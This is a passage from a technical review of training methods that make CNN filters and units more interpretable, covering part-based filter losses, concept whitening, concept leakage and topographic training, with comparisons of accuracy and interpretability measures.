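The second measure, location instability, is how much the distance between a filter's peak and a marked point, such as the head, varies across images. It divides each distance by the image diagonal, takes the standard deviation over the 100 images with the strongest responses, and averages over filters and marked points. For example, distances of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 in three images give an instability of 0.016, while 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35 give 0.12. A filter that responds to an unnamed part, such as half a head, can still have low instability.

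In the first paper, the instability of VGG-16 on the animal-part data fell from 0.144 to 0.085. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, this is a fall from 46 pixels to 27. But the modified network had an extra layer, so in the extension Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary networks with an extra ordinary layer. The results for the single-category task were:

| Network | Animal parts: ordinary | Extra layer | Filter loss | Birds: ordinary | Extra layer | Filter loss |
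|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.146 | 0.136 | 0.091 | 0.150 | 0.118 | 0.070 |
| VGG-M | 0.147 | 0.130 | 0.090 | 0.148 | 0.107 | 0.065 |
| VGG-S | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.090 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.073 |
| VGG-16 | 0.144 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.097 | 0.076 |

For VGG-16, the extra layer accounts for about 40 per cent of the improvement on the animal-part data and about two thirds on the bird data. The modified version of every network still did better than the control.

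A filter can have low instability without following a part if it always peaks near the centre of the image. If the marked points were equally likely to be anywhere in a square image, a filter with peaks in random places would have an instability of about 0.175. A filter that always peaked in the centre would have about 0.10, even though its peak did not depend on the animal. Heads in cropped photographs vary less in position, so the central filter's instability would probably be lower still. The pictures of the filters' fields are evidence against this explanation because they show filters responding to the same part in different photographs, but they are selected examples.

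### What the loss adds to the mask

The most informative experiments in the extension trained networks with the mask but without the filter loss. For single-category networks on the Pascal data, the location instability was:

| Network | Ordinary | Extra layer | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
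| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

By this measure, the loss contributes almost nothing, and in VGG-16 the result is slightly better without it. The mask never moves the peak, so hiding activations during the test cannot explain the improvement. The mask probably works through training. The next layer receives only the activations around the peak, so a filter helps classification only if it peaks somewhere informative.

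The loss made more difference in the lower of the two modified layers. In VGG-16, instability there fell on the animal-part data from 0.142 in the ordinary network to 0.136 with the mask alone and 0.118 with both the mask and the loss. On the Pascal data, it fell from 0.139 to 0.134 and 0.126. The loss accounts for most of these reductions, although they are smaller than those in the top layer.

Zhang and colleagues also measured purity, the share of a filter's activity that lies inside the diamond before the mask removes the rest. On the Pascal data, the loss raised purity from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S. The loss therefore concentrates activity, which it directly rewards. But even with the loss, 43 per cent of the activity in VGG-16 lay outside the diamond, so the mask makes the filters look cleaner than they are.

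The category term of the loss also made filters respond more selectively to one category. In VGG-16 networks that made a separate yes-or-no decision for each Pascal animal, a filter's average peak was 949 for its own category and 82 for the others, a ratio of about 12. With the mask alone, the peaks were 40.5 and 12.9, a ratio of about 3. The effect was weaker in VGG-S, where the ratio rose only from 2.3 to 3.1.

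There is no such control for part interpretability, so the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 could come from the mask, the loss, the extra layer or any combination of them.

### Accuracy

The table shows the percentage of Pascal images that each network classified correctly:

| Network | One category, ordinary | Mask only | Mask and filter loss | Six categories, ordinary | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
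| AlexNet | 95.40 | 93.98 | 93.93 | – | – |
| VGG-M | 96.82 | 93.13 | 94.17 | 81.93 | 88.03 |
| VGG-S | 97.74 | 93.83 | 95.47 | 78.15 | 86.13 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 97.02 | 95.39 | 89.71 | 91.60 |

In the single-category task, every modified network was less accurate than the original. In VGG-16, accuracy fell from 98.66 to 95.39 per cent, more than tripling the error rate. The mask alone lowered accuracy in all four networks. Adding the loss lowered it further in VGG-16, made hardly any difference in AlexNet, and recovered part of the decline in VGG-M and VGG-S.

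This partly supports the objection in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) that removing activations in the forward pass can limit what a network can represent. The mask removes distant activations, however strong, rather than weak ones as the paper describes, and this could be a greater loss.

With six categories, the modified networks did better than the originals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training made later learning easier, but they didn't test this. The comparison also doesn't control for the extra layer, which might explain some of the gain.

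They also report gains for networks that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each animal. With 30 animals, for example, VGG-M's accuracy rose from 96.73 to 97.99 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret, because a network that always output "no" would be right in 29 out of 30 decisions, or 96.7 per cent.

The extension also tested single filters as classifiers, counting an image as a bird if the filter's peak activation exceeded a threshold. With the best threshold, filters averaged 72.1 per cent accuracy in the ordinary VGG-16 and 82.4 per cent in the modified one. A single filter in the modified network therefore carried more information about the category, though only ablation could show how much the network relied on it.

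The modified networks were also somewhat easier to fool with adversarial changes. The average change needed to fool the modified VGG-M was 0.00243, compared with 0.00302 for the original. For VGG-16 the difference was small, 0.00280 compared with 0.00293. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the modified networks rely on parts and neglect textures.

### Which parts the filters chose

Both papers report that the filters usually came to respond to heads, and Zhang and Zhu repeat this in their survey. They attribute it to the head being the most distinctive part of most animals. But when Zhang and colleagues named filters by hand for the extension, the most common part varied by animal. About 90 per cent of the named filters for cats responded to eyes, noses, mouths or ears, and about 56 per cent of those for cows responded to parts of the face. The torso was the most common part for birds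 (37 per cent of filters), dogs (39 per cent), sheep (52 per cent) and horses (75 per cent).

The loss treats each filter separately and has no term that encourages filters to respond to different parts, so many filters in a layer respond to the same few parts. A network can reach a high average score even if most of its filters detect the torso and none detects the legs.

Naming filters by hand made some errors easier to understand. When VGG-16 misclassified an image as an animal, Zhang and colleagues could show which region a filter had wrongly detected as a particular part.

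### Limits of the design

The extension lists several restrictions. The loss assumes that each image contains one object, so a photograph of two cats violates the assumption that a part appears only once. The loss suits only late layers, because early layers mostly respond to textures, and it cannot produce a useful texture filter in any layer.

The loss also assumes that categories do not share parts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the eyes of dogs and cats appear in different surroundings and so need different filters. More categories therefore leave fewer filters for each. A layer of 512 filters has about 17 for each of 30 animals, but only about one for every two categories in ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues expect accuracy to suffer with that many categories unless the layer is much larger.

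### Residual networks and the question of replication

Zhang and colleagues left residual networks out of both papers because skip connections mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map. This is a serious gap because residual networks were already in wide use. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) partly filled it in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* by comparing a newer method with the filter loss. In the single-category task on the Pascal data, the filter loss lowered accuracy from 97.77 to 93.30 per cent in ResNet-18 and from 98.29 to 96.55 per cent in DenseNet-121, which also has many connections that skip layers.

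Shen and colleagues also found that the filters respond only to small, roughly ball-shaped areas, which together cover little of the image. They argue that the measures in the first paper suit only parts of this shape. Quanshi Zhang, the first author of both earlier papers, is the corresponding author of this one, which makes the criticism notable but also means the paper isn't an independent replication. Their accuracy figures for the filter loss in VGG-16 on the Pascal and bird data are identical to the 2018 figures, so they probably copied them rather than retraining the networks.

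*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018), another paper from an overlapping team, first applies the filter loss, then estimates how much each filter, and so each part, contributes to the network's score for an image. If a filter responds to something other than its supposed part, the method attributes that filter's contribution to the wrong part.

No independent group seems to have published a replication. Varshneya and colleagues discuss the method but compare their own networks with ordinary ones. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) do the same in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, which ties filters to whole categories instead of parts.

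*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) objects that the filters are not specific to a category. This does not fit the category term of the loss or the measured activations, at least for VGG-16. The paper also objects that someone still has to find out afterwards what each filter responds to, using a method such as Network Dissection. This is correct, and Zhang and colleagues had to name the filters by hand.

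## Other training constraints on filters and neurons

The part-based filter loss of Zhang and colleagues can train a filter to respond to a bird's head but not to the sky behind the bird, because its templates reward activity only in a small area around one peak. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) groups this loss with two successors, one that lets filters cover whole regions and one that ties filters to classes. Other methods align units with labelled concepts, or arrange them on a grid so that neighbouring units resemble one another. Most of these constraints improve the measure they target but usually reduce accuracy. There is much less evidence that they also make the units easier to explain in other ways.

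### Filters that respond as a group

Shen and colleagues replaced the templates with a comparison between filters. Their compositional CNNs divide a layer's filters into K groups, and the loss rewards filters for responding like the others in their group and unlike the rest of the layer:

```
s(i,j) = correlation(i,j) + 1

loss = − Σ  (total s within the group) / (total s between the group and all filters)
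      groups
```

The correlation compares the feature maps of filters i and j position by position over all the training images. It is high if both filters respond in the same places in the same images. Adding 1 keeps s from becoming negative.

Suppose a layer has four filters in two groups of two. Filters in the same group have a correlation of 0.8, so their s is 1.8, and each filter's s with itself is 2. The total within each group is 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6. If filters in different groups are uncorrelated, the four pairs between groups add 4 × 1 = 4 to each group's total, so each group's ratio is 7.6/11.6, or 0.66. If the correlation between groups falls to −0.5, those pairs add only 2, and the ratio rises to 7.6/9.6, or 0.79.

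After each pass through the training images, the method regroups the filters with spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing items by pairwise similarity. Shen and colleagues used five groups for most single-category tasks, and 16 for detailed face images and for several animal categories at once. With several categories, a further training term encourages the same groups to activate for images of the same category.

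The loss has no term for shape, so a group of filters can come to represent a torso, a wing, the background or a pattern that people would not recognise. Since the loss makes the filters in a group similar, a layer with five groups may represent far fewer patterns than it has filters.

The table shows accuracy on the Pascal animals, in per cent, with the part-based filter loss for comparison:

| Network | One animal, ordinary | Part-based loss | Grouping loss | Six animals, ordinary | Part-based loss | Grouping loss |
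|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 97.07 | – | 96.29 | 87.51 | – | 86.37 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 | 89.71 | 91.60 | 87.51 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 97.88 | – | 97.30 | – | – | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 | 96.55 | 97.52 | 91.28 | – | 91.75 |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.70 | – | 98.14 | 93.48 | – | 92.66 |

With one animal, the grouping loss lowered accuracy in all six networks by 0.6 to 1.5 points, a smaller drop than the part-based loss caused. With six animals, it lowered accuracy in three of four networks.

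To measure interpretability, Shen and colleagues calculated what share of a filter's active area falls on each of a few large regions, such as the head, torso, legs and background. The entropy of these shares is the filter's inconsistency. A filter with 70 per cent of its area on the head, 20 per cent on the torso and 10 per cent on the background scores 1.2 bits, and one spread evenly over four regions scores 2 bits. They plotted inconsistency against diversity, the share of pixels that the layer covers, because it is easier for a filter to be consistent when it responds to less of the image. At the same diversity, the compositional networks were more consistent than ordinary networks and those with the part-based loss.

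The definition of diversity favours the method, though. A pixel counts as covered if it lies in the active area of at least 20 per cent of the filters. With five groups, the average group contains 20 per cent of the filters, so one group that responds to the sky is roughly enough to cover it. When filters respond independently, 20 per cent of them are rarely active at the same pixel.

By the same measure, the filters of ordinary networks were hardly more consistent than feature maps shuffled at random between images. This seems to contradict Network Dissection, probably in part because the thresholds differ. Network Dissection counts only the strongest activations, while reaching a high diversity requires counting weaker, less specific ones too.

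### Filters assigned to classes

Liang and colleagues tie the filters in the last convolutional layer to whole classes, using a table of gates with one row per class and one column per filter. Each gate is between 0 and 1, and the largest gate in every column is 1. For example:

```
          filter 1   filter 2   filter 3
plane        1          0         0.3
ship         0          0          1
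cat          0          1          0
```

During training, the network classifies images in two ways. On the standard path, the final layer receives all the feature maps unchanged. On the gated path, the network first multiplies each map by the gate for the image's correct class, so for a photograph of a plane it keeps filter 1, removes filter 2 and reduces filter 3 to 30 per cent. The combined objective is

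```
loss = classification loss, standard path
     + λ₁ · classification loss, gated path
     + λ₂ · (penalty if the gates add up to more than a set limit)
```

The penalty pushes most gates towards zero, and training determines which filters belong to which classes, including which ones similar classes share. The gated path would not be enough on its own, because it uses the correct label to select filters, and the final layer could infer the label from which maps are not zero. The standard path does not use the label to select filters, so a plane filter that also activates on cats would cause errors there.

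Training alternates between the two paths because the gated path blocks most filters, so its gradient would be too weak compared with the standard path's. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one in every three passes through the training images uses the gated path and adjusts both the gates and the network's weights. After each step, the method divides every column by its largest gate and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The other passes use the standard path and adjust only the weights. The gates are not needed after training.

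To check that filters had become more specific, Liang and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each filter's activity and its most closely related class, then averaged it over the layer. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this score rose from 0.11 to 0.16, and accuracy rose from 91.7 to 91.9 per cent. In a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.63, but accuracy fell from 69.8 to 67.8 per cent. They describe accuracy as comparable or slightly better, which is too generous for ImageNet.

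A shortage of filters may explain the loss. The average gate in the ImageNet network was 0.0016, so each filter's gates add up to about 1.6 over the 1,000 classes. Over the 512 filters, each class's gates add up to about 0.8, which is less than one full filter. The CIFAR-10 network had 64 filters for ten classes, and almost every filter belonged to a single class.

A filter tied to one class also can't detect an object that several classes share, such as a bed. Shen and colleagues similarly object that class-specific filters can't represent finer patterns such as object parts.

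### Training for and against class selectivity

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested whether networks benefit from learning class-selective units at all, which ablation can't show. They added average selectivity to the training loss:

```
loss = classification loss − α · average class selectivity
```

A positive α rewards units for preferring one class, and a negative α penalises them for it. The average gives every convolutional layer equal weight, however many units the layer has. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with each setting.

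In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, average selectivity without the extra term was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6 per cent. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Accuracy dropped below that level only when selectivity was under about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more than penalising it did. Even the smallest reward lowered accuracy significantly, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25 per cent.

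Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in two other networks trained on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-20 kept its accuracy with 2.5 times less selectivity, and a version of VGG-16 lost half a percentage point with five times less.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination with the highest selectivity. In the networks as a whole, this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Those layers apparently still had combinations of units that separated the classes well, even though their single units separated them less well.

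These experiments are strong evidence that networks don't need highly class-selective units, but they provide little evidence about units that detect parts or objects shared by many classes. A penalty on class selectivity could even make such units more common.

The results fit the drop in accuracy from class-specific gates on ImageNet better than the absence of a drop on CIFAR-10. One difference is that the gates act only on the last convolutional layer, where features are already close to classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they restricted their term to the last three layers. The gates also do not maximize selectivity, and a filter can keep a weak response to other classes with little penalty.

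According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it is unsettled whether monosemanticity benefits models. The review cites one study in which making neurons less monosemantic (less devoted to a single feature) improved performance, and another that found a positive correlation between monosemanticity and a model's capacity.

### Concept whitening

The methods above leave it to training to decide what each filter responds to. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, choose the concepts in advance and supply example images of each. Their method replaces one of the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel separately, with a layer that performs two steps:

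```
1. whitening:  z = W·(v − mean),  with W chosen so that the channels
               have variance 1 and no correlation with one another
2. rotation:   output = Qᵀ·z,     with Q chosen so that images of
               concept j have high values on axis j
```

Here v is the list of channel values at one position in the image. The second step is possible because whitened data stay white under any rotation, so the method can use the rotation that suits the concepts.

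Suppose a layer has two channels with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The average lamp image has the values (2, 1) and the average bed image (1, 2). The channels vary mostly together, with a variance of 1.8 along their shared direction and only 0.2 along the direction of their difference. Whitening measures each image along these two directions and divides by the standard deviations:

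```
                       lamp             bed             cosine similarity
original channels      (2, 1)           (1, 2)          0.8
after whitening        (1.58, −1.58)    (1.58, 1.58)    0
after rotation         (2.24, 0)        (0, 2.24)       0
```

Before whitening, the two concepts look alike because both are high on what the channels share. Afterwards they are at right angles, and a rotation of 45 degrees gives each its own axis. (I picked the numbers so that the result is exact. Whitening removes correlations over the whole dataset and does not guarantee that two given concepts end up at right angles.)

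As with the gates, training alternates between two steps. The network trains to classify images as usual for 20 batches, with Q fixed. The method then runs the concept images through the network and adjusts only Q, using a formula that keeps it a rotation. An already trained network needs only one more pass through the data.

Chen and colleagues took their concept images from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, by cropping out objects of 80 kinds. They then trained networks to recognise the 365 kinds of scene in Places365, with three concepts in each run:

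| Network | Ordinary | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The method thus barely reduces accuracy. This is not very surprising, because it constrains only a few axes and leaves the others free.

Chen and colleagues measured how well the layer separated concepts by dividing the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. In a ResNet-18 with seven concepts, this ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.35. The ratio was still 0.85 in a control network trained to classify the concepts from the first few channels of an ordinary layer, so learning to tell concepts apart does not by itself make their representations orthogonal.

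The similarity between different concepts dropped from about 0.74 to 0.05, and the reported ratios imply that the similarity within a concept dropped too, from roughly 0.8 to 0.14. Two airplane pictures have little in common in the whitened layer apart from their value on one axis. Whitening is designed to remove shared variation, so the lower ratio mostly confirms that the layer works as intended.

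An axis may not detect the concept it is named after. In the second layer of the ResNet-18, the top-ranked pictures on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis. In the 16th layer, the top pictures showed airplanes. Chen and colleagues reasonably present this as a way to see how a network builds up a concept, but it requires looking at the images as well as the label.

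They also acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict, because concepts such as airplanes and sky occur together. They suggest allowing correlated axes within a topic and decorrelating only the topics.

Later researchers have applied the method to other networks. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) builds the same layer into a network for materials science. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) whitens CLIP after training, without changing CLIP's scores for image-text pairs. On CIFAR-100, the resulting axes corresponded to groups such as animals, vehicles, plants and food. Some axes stayed mixed, because an axis is uniquely determined only if its strength differs clearly from that of its neighbours.

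### Concept leakage

Chen and colleagues measured the purity of each axis by testing whether images of its concept have higher values on it than images of the other 79 concepts. Most of their axes did better on this test than the best single filter of an ordinary network. But the test does not rule out that an axis also carries other information, or that other axes carry information about its concept.

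Such extra information, known as concept leakage, is a well-studied problem in concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a set of labelled concepts and then predict the final label from those estimates alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In inter-concept leakage, the estimate for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true labels do. In task leakage, the estimate for a concept carries more information about the final label than the concept itself does.

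In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, for example, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, using a set of digits that contained neither. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two estimates. The true concept labels were "no" for every image, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. The estimates are continuous numbers, and how much a digit resembles a 4 gives a clue to which digit it is.

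Even meaningless concepts leak. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the digit images with random planes and used the side on which each image fell as a "concept". The table shows how well such concepts distinguished odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Yes-or-no labels | Continuous estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

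Rounding the estimates to yes or no therefore reduces leakage but does not remove it.

They then tested concept whitening on a small network that decided whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left six axes free. Most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so they chose a run that passed all three of Chen and colleagues' checks. A separate small network could then identify 1s, 2s or 3s with over 95 per cent accuracy from the full feature map of any single axis. Always answering "no" would be right about 83 per cent of the time, so this accuracy is well above guessing but less impressive than it first appears.

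One reason is that the checks use a single number per feature map, but the map's spatial pattern can reveal the digit. Another is that uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x².

The probe detects information whether or not the network uses it. In Mahinpei and colleagues' network, only one pooled average per axis reached the final decision, so most of what the probe found in the spatial patterns could not have affected it. In Chen and colleagues' deeper networks, later filters receive the whole map, so leakage could have a greater effect.

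*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states the requirement more generally. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information about the concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. A ranking test provides evidence about sufficiency but little about minimality.

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) offers two scores for the second kind of problem. The oracle impurity score measures whether one concept's representation predicts other concepts better than its true labels would, so it doesn't penalise a model because airplanes and sky occur together. The niche impurity score measures whether a concept can be predicted from representations that should be unrelated to it, and a score of 0.5 means no leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both scores to evaluate models designed to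 limit such extra information.

Both scores can miss a detector that relies on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) applied them to models of different depths, trained on artificial images of two objects. Both scores indicated no leakage, yet some models' estimates for one object depended on pixels outside that object's region. The scores only compare the estimates with the true labels, so finding this error requires changing parts of the image, as in an occlusion test.

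### Units on a grid

In the brain, neighbouring neurons often have similar functions. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, introduced a training loss called TopoLoss to give artificial networks a similar layout, and report that it did so without a large loss of performance. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, asked whether such a layout also makes units easier to interpret. They placed the units of a small vision transformer on a grid of 16 × 24 and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours:

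```
loss = classification loss + α · Σ |w(i) − w(j)|²     over neighbouring units i and j
```

They trained three networks for each of three values of α, on 100 ImageNet classes. To measure causal effect, they picked the 16 units that responded most strongly to a class, copied those units' values from an image of that class into the network's processing of another image, and recorded how much the class score changed. They divided this by the change for 16 random units:

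| α | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units | Monosemanticity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

So the most active units had more effect in the topographic networks, and this held for all three networks with α = 1. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the test treats 60 combinations of class and network as independent. A test on the averages of the three networks gave p = 0.08. In a smaller transformer with four layers, the ratio never exceeded 1.42.

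Ranka and colleagues call the groups of 16 units clusters, but the units in them are only slightly closer together than random units. The chosen units were 9.95 grid steps apart on average, compared with 10.62 for random units and 2.1 for a compact block of 4 × 4 units. The penalty may have increased the effect simply by making units more alike, since 16 units that carry the same signal add up to a larger change.

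Monosemanticity did not change. The measure is based on how evenly a unit responds to the 100 classes, so it would miss a unit that became a cleaner detector of wheels or stripes. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a measure based on image similarity, such as the one Pach and colleagues used for CLIP.

They also report that a sparse autoencoder used fewer active features to describe the topographic networks, 1,134 instead of 1,274, and take this as tentative evidence of less superposition. But they say the autoencoder keeps only 32 features active, which doesn't match either number. Accuracy accounts for 72 per cent of the variation in the number of active features, so the drop may partly reflect the topographic networks' slightly lower accuracy.

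### Whether the network relies on the aligned units

To test whether the network uses an aligned axis, Chen and colleagues shuffled the axis's values between images and divided the resulting loss by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means the axis has no effect. Shuffling the "airplane" axis clearly raised the loss for airfields but left the ratio for bedrooms close to 1. This is good evidence that the network uses the axis, but it does not show that the axis is the network's only source of information about airplanes.

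In the whitened digit network, the final layer gave a weight of 0.874 to the axis for 1s and 0.056 to the axis for 2s, although both digits are equally relevant to whether a number is less than 4. The network more likely recognised 2s through the axes that had no assigned concept than largely ignored them. The small weight may therefore accurately describe how much the network used the axis for 2s, but it is misleading about how much the network used the concept.

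Liang and colleagues removed all the filters whose gate for "plane" was above 0.5, and their CIFAR-10 network stopped recognising planes. An ordinary network still recognised planes after they removed the 10 per cent of its filters that responded most strongly to planes. They removed about six filters from each network, but they had less information about which filters mattered in the ordinary one. In an ordinary VGG-16, Bau and colleagues nearly eliminated recognition of a class by removing the 4 per cent of units in a layer that mattered most to it. Class-specific training may not make a network depend on fewer filters, but it does make those filters easy to find, because they can be read from the gate values.

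### Gains on other measures

Improvements are most convincing when the training did not reward them directly. Liang and colleagues, for example, measured how well a single filter's active area outlined the animal in Pascal photographs, which training with the gates did not directly reward. The average IoU for cats rose from 0.38 to 0.47, and it rose for most other animals too, probably because a filter that serves fewer classes responds less to the background and to other objects.

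*Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through weight similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) shows that a constraint can succeed on the measure it targets but fail on a closely related one. Truong and Hasson arranged 121 units on a grid in small CNNs and compared a penalty that made neighbours' incoming weights similar with one that made their activations similar. Both penalties were meant to produce patches of units with similar responses.

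Only the weight penalty produced a smooth layout. The activation penalty produced many pairs of almost perfectly correlated units scattered among uncorrelated ones, which was enough to lower the loss. On handwritten digits, similar units were often no closer together than in a network without any penalty. Networks trained with the weight penalty also kept more of their accuracy when Truong and Hasson added noise to the final layer's weights, although moderate penalties lowered accuracy by up to three points. The smooth layout partly follows from the penalty itself, since units with the same input and similar weights are bound to respond alike.

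*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) tries to avoid constraining single neurons. It attaches a small trainable module to the representations of an existing vision-language model and trains it with a forward-forward algorithm, an alternative to backpropagation. Although training did not reward sparse activity, the module's neurons became monosemantic, responding to concrete objects in early layers and to properties of the surroundings in later ones. But these neurons belong to the added module, so they may not correspond to anything the original model uses, a limitation shared by sparse autoencoder features.
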